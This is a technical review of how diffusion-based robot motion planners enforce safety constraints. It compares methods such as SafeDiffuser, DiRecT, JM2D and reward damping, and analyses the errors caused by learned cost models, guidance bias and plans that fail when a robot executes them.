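If the radius is 2 and k = 0.5, then at the state (1, 0), b is −3 and its gradient is (2, 0), so the first component of u must be at least 0.75. If the diffusion model proposes (0.2, 0.3), the planner changes this to (0.75, 0.3), which moves the state outward faster and leaves its sideways motion as proposed.

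This basic version, the robust-safe diffuser, can trap states. Once a state has left an obstacle, it can't cross back through it during denoising, even if the rest of the route forms on the other side. Xiao and colleagues propose two variants to avoid this. The relaxed-safe diffuser allows violations early, then tightens the condition until none remain, with some extra denoising steps at the end. The time-varying-safe diffuser starts with a weaker constraint that every state already meets and gradually tightens it to the real one, as if the obstacle were growing to its full size.

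They compared all three with classifier guidance in a maze with added obstacles. The two constraint columns below give the barrier function's value, which should be at least 0.

| Method | Simple constraint | Complex constraint | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no safety steering | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.016 |
| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.502 |
| Classifier guidance only near the boundary | −0.853 | −0.995 | 0.470 |
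| SafeDiffuser's three variants | about 0 | about 0 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

Classifier guidance halved the task score and still left plans well inside the obstacles. On the complex constraint, it did worse than no steering. SafeDiffuser's constraint values were below zero by less than a millionth, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to rounding or to the gaps between denoising steps. Each SafeDiffuser step took about twice as long as a step with classifier guidance.

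SafeDiffuser enforced its constraints much better than classifier guidance in these results. Because the results don't include predicted costs, we can't tell whether classifier guidance exploited its classifier or was poorly tuned. Classifier guidance worked better for a simulated walking robot under a low roof, where it raised the barrier value from −9.4 to −0.6, but SafeDiffuser reached 0 and scored higher on the task, 0.31 against 0.21.

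SafeDiffuser's guarantee covers the planned state at each timestep. It doesn't cover the path between states, for which Xiao and colleagues suggest a separate low-level controller. It also doesn't cover what a robot does when it follows the plan, and Giaretta and colleagues later saw frequent collisions at that stage. The method requires a known constraint that has a gradient everywhere.

### Alternatives to constraining every noisy sample

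*DiRecT* (2026) starts from the observation that safety constraints apply to finished plans. A half-denoised plan isn't a route that any robot will follow, so Giaretta and colleagues see no reason to make it avoid obstacles, and they argue that doing so distorts the result. At each step, their planner

1. makes an ordinary denoising update;
2. estimates the finished plan x̂₀ from the updated sample;
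3. finds an allowed plan y that is close to x̂₀ and, if the user has added a further cost, scores well on it;
4. adds √aₙ · (y − x̂₀) to the noisy sample.

Without a further cost, the third step projects the estimated finished plan onto the set of allowed plans. The factor √aₙ, the share of signal in the sample, scales the correction. Early in denoising it may be 0.1, so a one-meter correction moves the sample by 10 centimeters, but by the end it is close to 1. The planner returns the last y, which meets the constraint if an allowed plan exists and the solver finds it.

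In the maze where projected diffusion avoided the added obstacles in only 22 of 100 runs, *DiRecT* avoided them in 97 and gradient guidance in 4. In a narrower layout, *DiRecT* avoided them in 94 runs, projected diffusion in 78 and gradient guidance in none. But projected diffusion did the task poorly in that layout, scoring only 0.16 against 1.62 for *DiRecT*. On the arm task, *DiRecT* was safe in all 100 runs, gradient guidance in 88 and projected diffusion in 77. Giaretta and colleagues gave the older methods the same approximate dynamics as *DiRecT*, so missing dynamics can't explain the difference.

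They also tested projecting only at the end, on groups of up to 20 robots that had to avoid each other. *DiRecT* was safer, especially with larger groups. Projecting only at the end had done nearly as well as the alternatives in the arm and hopping experiments, but it may work less well when the unsteered plans need many corrections that affect one another.

The choice of method matters less when the constraint is simple. When simulated agents pushed T-shaped blocks under a speed limit, projection at every step and *DiRecT* both met the limit every time. Their task scores were also close, at 0.89 and 0.92 for one pair of variants.

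Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, go further and give up the guarantee during sampling. Their method, JM2D, addresses robots with a backup maneuver, such as braking to a stop. A diffusion planner may propose a plan that leaves no safe backup, so JM2D generates the plan and the backup together. At each denoising step it

- completes the current plan in several different ways;
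- pairs the results with candidate backups;
- gives zero weight to pairs that break the constraint;
- moves the sample toward the weighted average of the remaining pairs.

This method needs only a way to evaluate finished pairs, so it works for constraints that have no gradient or easy projection. If the final pair still breaks the constraint, a separate optimization step repairs it.

In mazes with thickened walls, Jung and colleagues compared JM2D with a planner that checked its plans only after generating them. Both kept the robot safe, because the same safety module could override either one. The module overrode JM2D in 24% of timesteps and the other planner in 52%, and the robot reached its goal slightly more often with JM2D (94% against 90%). When the backup could accelerate in only two directions, the gap in success rates widened to 28 percentage points (88% against 60%).

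In a simpler test, JM2D produced more plausible samples than projection did. The training data formed a ring, and a new constraint allowed only a small part of it. Projection made all 64 samples meet the constraint, but 31 lay far outside the ring. With JM2D, 60 of the 64 met the constraint and stayed within the ring. Jung and colleagues traced one of projection's misplaced samples and found that early noise had carried it toward an allowed region outside the ring, and projection then kept it there.

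They also ran the arm task with four layouts of added obstacles. The first three come from Römer and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows how often the arm reached its goal safely.

| Method | Top left | Top right | Both | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | 13% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints | 87% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| JM2D | 77% | 83% | 84% | 75% |

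JM2D's success depended on how accurately it estimated finished plans. Using 10 denoising steps per estimate instead of 1 raised its success rate in the cluttered layout from 34% to 73%. The extra steps require more computation, and the method also needs the prior to generate at least some allowed plans.

Results for the same method vary widely between papers. Gradient guidance was safe in 88% of Giaretta and colleagues' arm runs, but succeeded in at most 13% of runs in the other two studies. Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints reached 98% in its own paper and 66% to 87% on comparable layouts in Jung and colleagues' tests. The papers used different obstacles, time limits and settings, and each paper's new method performed best overall. Small differences between constraint methods therefore mean little, though all three studies found that handling constraints well made planners far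 safer than an unsteered one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling*, keep projection but vary how often it happens. Their planner, MD-COAS, has no learned prior. It samples sequences of controls, simulates them with known dynamics and moves toward the ones with the lowest cost. A soft penalty gives slightly unsafe candidates a small weight, because excluding them all could leave the planner with almost no candidates in a crowded scene. The planner also projects some candidates, more often when violations are large and enough compute is available.

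The projection replaces the free space around each obstacle with a convex region. For a disc, this region is the robot's side of a straight line that touches the disc's near edge. The planner finds the smallest change to the controls that keeps the path in these regions, then simulates the result and draws new lines.

On simulated maps with up to 28 separate obstacles, all of MD-COAS's plans were safe and reached the target. On the hardest maps, where overlapping shapes formed irregular obstacles, about half succeeded, though the other methods did worse. A version with a fixed projection schedule succeeded about as often but took longer. On the arm task, MD-COAS succeeded every time as the pillars grew, while the success rates of the two closest competitors fell to 82% and 73% with the largest pillars. MD-COAS took about 15 seconds per plan, compared with 4 or 5 for those competitors.

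He and colleagues state that their guarantee is only local. It applies to the straight-line approximations of the obstacles that the planner selects for correction, and the real path can differ from these approximations.

### What the guarantees assume

A plan can meet its constraint and still be dangerous if the constraint is too weak. For example, engineers might require a robot to stay 20 centimeters from people when it needs 50 to stop. The map must also be accurate, because an error in it acts like an error in a hand-written cost model, and projection can move plans into areas where the map is wrong.

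Projection can lead to exploitation even when nobody has trained a cost model. Suppose a warehouse map shows a new shelf but not the pallet beside it. Of 100 unsteered plans, 40 run through the shelf and 2 others through the pallet. Projection moves the 40 plans out of the shelf, but 30 of them then run through the pallet, because that is the nearest space the map shows as free. The planner's check now finds no violations, down from 40, but the number of unsafe plans has fallen only from 42 to 32.

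The planner must also be able to compute the projection. If the set of allowed plans is convex and not empty, a suitable solver can find the nearest one. When there are obstacles, solvers usually search near the current plan, so they may miss a better route around the other side of an obstacle or fail to find any allowed plan.

Safety margins can make this harder. A margin of 0.025 on each side closes every gap narrower than 0.05, which may leave no allowed route. Jung and colleagues blame such margins for the 0% success rate of Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints in the cluttered layout.

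*DDAT* needs an accurate simulator, and its basic projection assumes that the states a robot can reach in one timestep form a convex set. That assumption fails when a foot hits the ground, so a projected state may be one that the robot can't reach. Bouvier and colleagues found the effect small in their experiments.

### When the constraint is a learned cost model

Engineers can't write down every constraint. They may have recordings of dangerous driving, for example, but no formula for it. They could then train a cost model and allow every trajectory with a predicted cost below some limit. The projection formula still applies, but it now gives the smallest change that brings the plan's predicted cost below that limit. Some adversarial attacks solve the same problem to find the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel an input.

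In the earlier 300-step example, the cost model has a false slope of 0.02 in each of 600 coordinates. Suppose the plan has one more coordinate with a real slope of 0.3, so that moving it by one unit lowers both the predicted and the true cost by 0.3. Projection moves each coordinate in proportion to its slope, so each coordinate's contribution to the predicted cost reduction is proportional to its slope squared. The false slopes contribute 600 × 0.02² = 0.24 and the real one contributes 0.3² = 0.09, so 73% of the predicted reduction is false.

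If the plan starts with a predicted and true cost of 2 and the limit is 1, projection lowers the predicted cost to 1 but the true cost only to about 1.73. Each of the 600 coordinates moves by 0.06, so the change would be hard to see. Projection has one advantage here, because it stops as soon as the predicted cost meets the limit, whereas gradient guidance at a high scale would keep following the false slopes.

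When the constraint is learned, discarding rejected plans can be much safer than repairing them. Suppose 10% of unsteered plans are truly safe, 0.1% are unsafe but pass the cost model, and the cost model correctly rejects the rest. If the planner discards the rejected plans, about 1% of those that remain are unsafe. If it instead repairs them by projection so that they all pass, and a third pass only because of errors in the cost model, about 30% of all plans are unsafe.

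If the constraint were learned, the proofs behind these methods would still hold, but only for the learned function. SafeDiffuser, for instance, would guarantee that a learned barrier function is non-negative, which ensures safety only where that function is correct. Xiao and colleagues assume a known constraint and leave learning one from recorded trajectories to future work.

Including the dynamics in the projection could limit the damage, because a real robot can't make 600 independent small movements. But the dynamics, like the prior, wouldn't rule out an ordinary change of route. Bouvier and colleagues suggest learning the dynamics too where no accurate simulator exists, and projection could then produce movements that are possible only in the learned model.

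## Whether the error lies in the cost model or in the sampling step

Most of the failures described so far begin with a cost model that gives a dangerous plan a low score. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead blame common samplers, which they say push too hard toward high reward, even when the reward is simple and exactly right, because the samplers estimate the guidance term from too few samples. They note that earlier work traced reward hacking to the complexity of neural reward functions or to biases in how diffusion models learn.

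The two explanations partly concern different failures. If a cost model is perfect, the predicted cost of a finished plan equals its planned cost, so steering can't lower one without the other. A faulty sampler can still produce plans that are nearly identical to one another, implausible or impossible to follow, but the planner's check won't pass a plan that runs through an obstacle. Exploitation in the strict sense therefore requires an error in the cost model, though the sampler affects how strongly the planner pushes toward that error.

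### The exact guidance term and its shortcuts

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what exact steering requires at each noise level. They proved that the tilted distribution keeps its form when noise is added:

p̃ₙ(xₙ) ∝ pₙ(xₙ) · exp(−Vₙ(xₙ)), where Vₙ(xₙ) = −log E[exp(−λC(x₀)) | xₙ].

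Here pₙ is the prior after n steps of noise, and −∇Vₙ is the exact guidance term given earlier. A planner that adds this term to the prior's score at every step samples from the tilted distribution.

Planners usually replace Vₙ with something easier to compute. Suppose the earlier robot, which could pass a pillar on either side, has a noisy plan that is equally likely to become a left-hand route with a cost of 0 or a right-hand route with a cost of 4. The average of the two routes hits the pillar and has a cost of 10. With λ = 1, the exact term and the two common shortcuts give very different values.

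| Guidance term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −log E[exp(−λC(x₀))] | 0.67 |
| Average cost | λ · E[C(x₀)] | 2 |
| Cost of the average plan | λ · C(E[x₀]) | 10 |

Diffuser trains its reward network with squared error, so the network learns the average reward of the plans that a noisy trajectory could denoise to. Training-free guidance instead uses the cost of the average of those plans.

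What steers the plan is how these values change as it moves. Let q be the probability that the noisy plan ends up on the left. As q rises, the average cost falls at a rate of 4λ, while the exact term falls at a rate of

(1 − e^(−4λ)) / (q + (1 − q) · e^(−4λ)).

With λ = 5 and q = 0.5, the safe route is already likely and the exact rate is 2, but the shortcut's rate is 20, so it pushes toward that route ten times too hard. When q falls to 0.01, the safe route is rare and the exact rate rises to 100. The shortcut's rate is still 20, so it pushes only a fifth as hard as it should.

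Lu, Chen and colleagues train a network to learn the exact term instead. They add noise to several recorded samples and train the network to predict each sample's share of the total weight, where a sample's weight is exp(−λC). With unlimited data and network capacity, the network's gradient would be exact. In a two-dimensional test that kept the cost function fixed and changed only the guidance method, their method did best, especially at large guidance scales.

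A classifier trained on noisy samples partly avoids the problem with shortcuts. It predicts the average probability of "safe" over the possible outcomes, and exact guidance at a scale of 1 requires the logarithm of that average. This may be why the new method had no advantage over classifier guidance on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, where its FID was 3.17 against 2.97 for classifier guidance. A safety classifier therefore has a better theoretical basis than a network trained to predict a numerical cost, at least until engineers raise the scale above 1.

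### Overshoot with a perfect reward

A third approach is to complete the noisy sample in k random ways, average exp(−λC) over the results, and take the logarithm. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi et al., 2026) explains why this estimate is biased for any finite k. The average is unbiased, but the expected value of its logarithm differs from the logarithm of the true average.

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the effect of this bias in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The prior is a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and the reward is minus the squared distance from a target a. In terms of cost, C(x) = (x − a)². Write v for λs², the guidance scale times the variance. Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction

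2v / (1 + 2v)

of the way from m to a, and leaves a variance of s² / (1 + 2v). With k = 1, the mean instead moves a fraction

√(πv) · e^(−v) · erfi(√v),

where erfi is a standard function that equals about 1.65 at 1, and the variance shrinks to s² · e^(−2v). These formulas give the following values.

| λs² | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
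|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

Suppose recorded robots pass a shelf at an average distance of 1 meter, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, and the cost is lowest at 2 meters. With λ = 4, v is 1. Exact sampling gives an average distance of 1.67 meters and a standard deviation of 0.29 meters. The one-sample method gives an average of 2.08 meters and a standard deviation of 0.18 meters, so the average distance is greater than the 2 meters at which the cost is lowest.

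In this example, both shortcuts push exactly as hard as the one-sample estimate does on average, because uncertainty about the finished plan only adds a constant to the squared distance. The overshoot is therefore also relevant to Diffuser-style networks and training-free guidance.

The formulas describe a sampler that adds no fresh noise, but many planners add some at every step. With fresh noise, the mean shift is 1 − e^(−2v) and the remaining variance is s² · (1 − e^(−4v)) / (4v). For v = 1, the mean moves 0.86 of the way and 0.245 of the variance remains. This error is milder, but exact sampling would still need a guidance scale 3.2 times as high to move the mean that far.

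This extra push could be dangerous if the cost model has errors. In the earlier example with one false-safe trajectory in a million, about one plan in 500 was unsafe at a scale of 10, and nearly all were false-safe at 30. An engineer who set the scale to 10 might unknowingly get an effect closer to that of 30. The comparison is only suggestive, because choosing among separate groups of trajectories, as in that example, is a different process from overshoot in a bell curve.

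### Why more samples barely help

With k samples, the guidance term is a weighted average of k pushes, with the most weight on the samples that landed closest to the target. At best, it follows the closest sample. If the samples are drawn from a normal distribution, that sample is on average at most √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean, or about 2.0 for k = 8.

Dandapanthula and Boffi use this fact to prove that the distance between the k-sample and one-sample results grows at most in proportion to √(log k). Doubling this limit requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096. The estimate becomes exact as k goes to infinity, but each sample adds computation at every guided step.

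They propose to reduce the guidance scale early in sampling instead:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λ · uₜ),

where uₜ is the variance of the finished sample given the current noisy one. In the shelf example, uₜ starts at 0.25, so the scale starts at 1.33 instead of 4, and it rises to 4 as the uncertainty disappears. For a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, this schedule, called reward damping, makes one-sample guidance exact at no extra cost. A lower constant scale can't do the same. Reducing v from 1 to 0.55 would give the correct variance, but the mean would move 0.77 of the way instead of 0.67.

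For other distributions, engineers have to tune the schedule by hand, and it doesn't fix every sampler. The greedy method in *How to Guide Your Flow* never moves the mean past the target, but with λ and s² both equal to 1 it leaves only 0.2% of the variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that varying the scale over time cannot make that method exact. They also found that many practical noise schedules leave the finished sample partly dependent on the starting noise. This error weakens guidance and cancels some of the overshoot.

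Takakura and colleagues change the target instead. For an ordinary reward function, their basic method follows the gradient of the average reward, which a sampler can estimate without bias because it involves no logarithm. They prove that the reward rises and that the KL divergence between the guided and unguided denoising processes equals λ/2 times the gain. But a network trained with squared error also learns the gradient of the average, so removing the estimation error this way doesn't produce the tilted distribution.

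### The image experiments

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested their ideas on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Two of their rewards are simple arithmetic on pixels. One measures how blue an image is, and the other measures how much brighter a circle in the top right is than the rest. Ordinary guidance toward the first reward turned a picture of an artist by candlelight flat blue and removed the artist or the candles. Guidance toward the second removed a welder from a picture while brightening the circle. With damping, the images still earned high rewards but kept the artist, the candles and the welder.

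These failures can't come from flaws in a neural scorer, because none was used. But the rewards were exact only in a narrow sense. Someone who asks for a blue picture of an artist also wants the picture to show an artist, which the blueness score doesn't measure. The prior has to supply whatever the reward leaves out, and overshoot weakens the prior. The planning equivalent is a cost that correctly measures distance from obstacles but not whether a robot can follow the route.

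The examples with ImageReward, a learned scorer, look similar. Guided images of an archaeologist at work lacked the brush specified in the prompt, while damped ones included it. The evidence is mostly visual, with four images per setting, and the damping strength varied between prompts. For some prompts, the damped runs also used a different base scale from the ordinary ones.

In one test that does include numbers, a vision-language model estimated the probability that an image clearly showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", and the reward was based on this estimate. Over 20 images each, the estimate averaged 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damping. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the 0.63 result as reward hacking. But guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise, so this isn't exploitation by the definition used here. It looks more like the sampler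 failed to optimize its reward.

### Choosing between separate routes

Overshoot occurs within one cluster of samples. Dandapanthula and Boffi found a different failure when the data form several clusters, such as routes to the left and right of a building. In their simplest case, two bell curves are equally common, one on each side of zero, and every negative sample incurs a fixed penalty R. Exact tilting picks the positive side with probability

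1 / (1 + e^(−λR)),

or about 95% when λR = 3. As with the flat collision cost described earlier, guidance gets no gradient, so it picks the right side half the time however many samples it uses per step.

A smoother reward helps only partly. The sampler's random completions mostly stay in the same cluster as the noisy sample, so a distant cluster barely affects the gradient, however good its reward. In a test with data on 18 squares of a checkerboard and a smooth reward that peaked at one point, exact samples had a total variance of 0.46. Guided samples had a variance of 1.93 with one completion per step and 1.40 with eight. They were more spread out than the exact samples because the sampler left samples in squares with low rewards, whereas within a single cluster guidance narrows the spread.

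A collision penalty that grows with depth inside the obstacle gives a planner a usable gradient. But this gradient mostly moves a plan locally, so a plan headed for the wrong side of a building may end up pressed against the wall.

A network trained on noisy plans can do better with a flat cost because it learns how the chance of a collision changes as a noisy plan moves, and that change is gradual even though the collision cost itself jumps. Another option is the REINFORCE estimator, which weights each random completion by its reward instead of differentiating the reward. But Takakura and colleagues found it heavily biased, even in a simple case where the ordinary estimate had no bias.

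### Picking the best of several plans

Best-of-n sampling generates n complete samples and keeps the one with the best score. With two equally common clusters, it fails only if all n samples come from the wrong cluster, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In 1,000 trials, Dandapanthula and Boffi measured success rates of 74% for n = 2 and 93% for n = 4, close to the predicted 75% and 94%. In the neon sign test, keeping the best of 16 images brought every method, including unguided sampling, to between 0.90 and 0.91.

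Best-of-n suits collision costs because it needs no gradient. If half of a planner's routes collide, the chance that all ten candidates collide is about one in a thousand. If 95% collide, that chance rises to about 60%, and the planner needs 59 candidates for a 95% chance of at least one safe route.

Lu and colleagues compared diffusion planners and found that unguided sampling followed by selection can beat guided sampling. Their recommended planner generates several unguided plans and executes the one that a learned critic rates highest. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, it scored 83.2 on average, compared with 13.3 for Diffuser. Selection accounts for only part of that gap, since the new planner also has a different network, spaces its planned states further apart and computes its actions separately.

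Sampling several plans and keeping the one with the lowest predicted cost doesn't protect against a wrong cost model. Suppose 10% of unguided plans are truly safe and 0.1% are false-safe, meaning they are unsafe but the cost model rates them as safe. If the model gives the false-safe plans the lowest scores, then the truly safe ones, then the rest, this method picks a false-safe plan whenever the sample contains one.

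| Candidates | Truly safe | False-safe | Openly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| 30 | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | below 0.01% |

Adding more candidates makes the plans safer at first and then more dangerous, much as raising the guidance scale did under exact sampling. Ki and colleagues saw inflated ratings when a critic chose among many plans, which fits this pattern.

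If the planner applies only a yes-or-no check and then picks at random among the plans that pass, the false-safe share stays at about 1% however many candidates it generates, as in the earlier example of discarding rejected plans. The larger numbers in the table come from ranking the plans that pass.

Unlike gradient guidance, selection is also limited to plans that the prior generates. If one in a million of those plans were false-safe, the planner would need about 700,000 candidates for a better-than-even chance of including one.

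### Plans that cross walls

The image results and bell curves leave open how much sampling error matters for planners. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, argue that inexact guidance is the main reason diffusion planners produce infeasible plans. They define the guidance gap as the distance between the exact gradient and the gradient of the average reward, which Diffuser's network learns. At each noise level, they prove, some noisy trajectory has a gap of at least

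c · √d / √(1 − aₙ),

where d is the number of values in the plan and c doesn't depend on d. Making a plan four times as long doubles this minimum. The proof covers only a worst case, so typical trajectories may have much smaller gaps.

Their remedy, LoMAP, pulls the plan back toward the recorded data after every guided step. The planner

1. estimates the finished plan from the current noisy one;
2. finds the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate;
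3. adds noise to them until they match the current noise level;
4. finds the few directions that account for 99% of their variation;
5. removes from the noisy plan everything outside those directions.

This needs no extra training. Unlike the projections used to enforce constraints, it keeps plans near the data, whether or not the data are safe.

LoMAP raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 151.9 in the largest Maze2D maze and from 77.5 to 82.8 on average in simulated running, hopping and walking. On AntMaze, it raised the average from 13.3 to 34.2, and from 55.3 to 86.7 with a two-level planner, which first chooses intermediate goals and then plans the motion between them. Lee and Choi also found that LoMAP produced fewer Maze2D plans that went through walls than Diffuser did.

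The wall test is weak evidence about inexact reward guidance, because the planner received only a start and a goal. Diffuser enforces those by overwriting entries in the plan, so errors in a reward gradient probably didn't cause the wall crossings. More likely causes are the overwriting itself, which is another approximation to exact sampling, and errors in the learned prior. The locomotion tasks use a reward gradient, and LoMAP improved results on them without changing the reward network. But a reward network is least reliable far from its training data, so keeping plans near the data could help by limiting errors in either the sampler or the reward network.

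An earlier method from the same group gives some evidence for the other side. In Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, the planner tests a plan by adding noise to it, denoising it again, and measuring how far the result lies from the original. The average distance is called the restoration gap:

gap(τ) = E‖τ − restore(τ + noise)‖.

A plan that resembles the training data should come back nearly unchanged, and one that crosses a wall should come back as a different route. In the large maze, wall-crossing plans did have larger gaps between the original and returned routes than normal plans.

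Computing the gap at every denoising step would be slow, so Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict it and used the network's gradient as extra guidance. The planner could exploit this second learned model too, and they warn that errors in its predictions could push plans in the wrong direction. They therefore added a penalty based on how much each part of the plan contributes to the predicted gap. Extreme contributions from a few transitions suggest that the prediction is misleading, so the penalty favors plans whose contributions are spread evenly.

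| Task | Diffuser | With gap guidance | With gap guidance and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Block stacking, average | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Locomotion, average | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

In the large maze, the planner without the penalty performed worse as the researchers increased the planning budget, and every penalty strength they tried did better than none. More computation should help a planner whose guiding model is correct, so the decline suggests that the planner was exploiting errors in the gap predictor. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues would have needed to show that the predicted gap kept falling while the true gap did not.

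### How to separate the two errors

The evidence that samplers overshoot is strong for bell curves, where the calculation is exact, and moderate for images. Overshooting explains lost variety and implausible samples well, but it doesn't explain unsafe plans that pass a safety check. Those require an error in the cost model, though the sampler probably determines how often such errors affect the plan. The size of each effect in real planners is unknown because neither planning study reports both predicted and true costs.

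An experiment in a simulated maze could measure both by combining two cost models with two samplers.

| | Exact sampling | Gradient guidance |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | Baseline | Effect of the sampler alone |
| Learned cost model | Effect of the cost model alone | Both effects together |

The true cost should be smooth, such as the depth to which a plan enters an obstacle, because gradient guidance can't use a simple count of collisions. Researchers could sample exactly by generating unguided plans and keeping each one with probability exp(−λC), which works for any nonnegative cost. Dandapanthula and Boffi used this kind of sampling to get exact results for their checkerboard. The sampling becomes slow at high scales. In the one-in-a-million example, accepting one plan would require generating about 115 at a scale of 5, about 1,500 at a scale of 10 and nearly a million at a scale of 30.

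Calculations with bell curves and Lu, Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional test already cover the top row for toy data. The missing test for planners would combine a learned cost model with exact sampling. If that combination produced nearly as many false-safe plans as gradient guidance does with the same cost model, better samplers would do little to prevent exploitation. If it produced far fewer, engineers could prevent much of the exploitation by correcting the sampler, even without a more accurate cost model.

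## Whether a plan that satisfies its constraints is safe when executed

A plan can be unsafe to follow even with an exact constraint and a good sampler. As the earlier disc example showed, projection can leave a planned jump across an obstacle. In a simpler version, the disc has radius 1 and center (0, 0), and the robot can move at most 0.5 units per timestep. Projection moves two consecutive positions from (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0) to (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both now pass the planner's check, but the straight path between them runs through the center of the disc and is 2 units long, four times as far as the robot can move in one timestep.

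The check tests the robot's positions but not the path between them, and it ignores the speed limit. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the other. A path around the edge of the disc would be safe, but it would be about 3.14 units long, and covering it in one timestep would take more than six times the robot's top speed. Enforcing the speed limit helps with both, because a straight step of 0.5 units between two points on the edge cuts only 0.032 units into the disc. Also keeping every position at least 0.031 units outside the edge would keep such a step out of the disc.

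In *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) check the whole path, including the motion between positions. They write the motion as a polynomial in time, so the clearance from an obstacle is also a polynomial, and they require it to be non-negative at every instant. For the straight path in the example, with time t running from 0 to 1, the squared distance from the center minus 1 is 4t² − 4t. This is 0 at both ends, so both positions pass, but it is −1 halfway. In one of their illustrations, checking two robots' constraints at 8 moments misses collisions between those moments. Their method can also include a speed limit, but it treats the robot as a point moving along a smooth curve, so it doesn't cover the limits of a real robot's motors and balance.

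### Safe plans that failed in a maze

Yang and colleagues measured how often a robot came to harm when it followed plans that met their constraint. They ran 100 episodes in the maze where classifier guidance had made no difference, with random starts and goals and the unsafe region near a narrow corner. For each planner, they report a planned margin, which is the smallest distance from the planned positions to the edge of the unsafe region, counted as negative inside the region. The remaining episodes in the table timed out.

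| Planner | Planned margin | Reached goal safely | Hit a wall | Entered unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, unguided | −0.924 | 52% | 26% | 21% |
| Truncated | about 0 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.010 | 36% | 40% | 23% |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 0.770 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Truncated is a simpler correction whose plans ended almost exactly on the region's edge. Both it and SafeDiffuser moved the planned positions out of the region, but neither made the robot safer than the unguided planner did. For SafeDiffuser, the difference between 23 and 21 entries could easily be chance, but the rise in wall collisions from 26 to 40 is less likely to be. Near a narrow corner, a plan that moves away from the unsafe region has little room before it reaches a wall.

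A plan with a positive margin can still cut through the region, as the SafeDiffuser plan that Yang and colleagues illustrate does. They don't report how many of the 23 entries came from such plans and how many from the robot drifting off its plan. With a margin of 0.010, or 1% of the region's radius, even a slight drift would be enough to put the robot inside the region. An engineer could widen SafeDiffuser's margin by enlarging the region in its constraint. This might reduce the entries, but it would leave even less room beside the wall.

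Yang and colleagues re-ran every baseline using the public code, and tested only SafeDiffuser's robust-safe variant. SafeDiffuser's developers might have tuned it better, but Giaretta and colleagues independently ran the same variant and also got poor results. The robot avoided the added obstacles in 4 of 100 runs in their first maze and never in a narrower one. It also spent more timesteps inside the obstacles with SafeDiffuser than with unguided plans, averaging 66 against 46 in the first maze and 279 against 104 in the narrower one. These averages vary widely between runs, and a few robots stuck inside an obstacle could raise them a lot. Both groups were comparing SafeDiffuser with a planner of their own.

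### Planning a route through familiar states

Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser (G2SD) handles safety before denoising starts. A neural network sorts the recorded states into groups, which become the nodes of a graph. Two nodes are linked if a recorded robot was in the first group and, 32 timesteps later, in the second. For each new task, the planner deletes the nodes whose typical states are unsafe and finds the lowest-cost route through the rest. An ordinary diffusion model then generates a short motion between each node and the next, with both ends fixed.

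The cost of a link combines its length with a penalty for transitions that are rare in the recordings. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalty, the plans kept further from the unsafe region, with the planned margin rising from 0.770 to 0.913. But the success rate fell from 98% to 80%, apparently because the robot couldn't reliably make some of the transitions.

G2SD also planned in about one second, compared with 41 for SafeDiffuser. But the test had only one unsafe region, which the planner could avoid by choosing a different route. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety for every arrangement of obstacles, and suggest adding a safety filter that acts while the robot moves.

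### When a correction pushes a plan off the data manifold

They also prove a theorem about how safety corrections can produce implausible plans. Consider a noisy trajectory at distance d from the data manifold. In one denoising step, three things change half the squared distance. Per unit of step size, the safety correction adds d · F, where F is the part of the correction that points directly away from the manifold. The diffusion model's score can take away at most d · S, where S is the greatest length the score can have. Random noise changes the distance by an amount that depends on the manifold's curvature, at most R/2 in either direction. The expected squared distance must therefore grow if

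F > S + R / (2d).

With S = 10 and R = 4, for example, a trajectory at distance 0.5 moves further away on average if F is above 14. At distance 0.1, F has to be above 30, so the theorem requires a much stronger correction when the trajectory is still close to the data.

The proof assumes that the manifold is smooth, every trajectory near it has a single nearest point on it, and the denoising step is small enough. If the recordings include several kinds of route, the result applies separately to each smooth piece of the manifold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, the theorem allows for noise that reduces the expected distance, but on a flat manifold noise always increases it.

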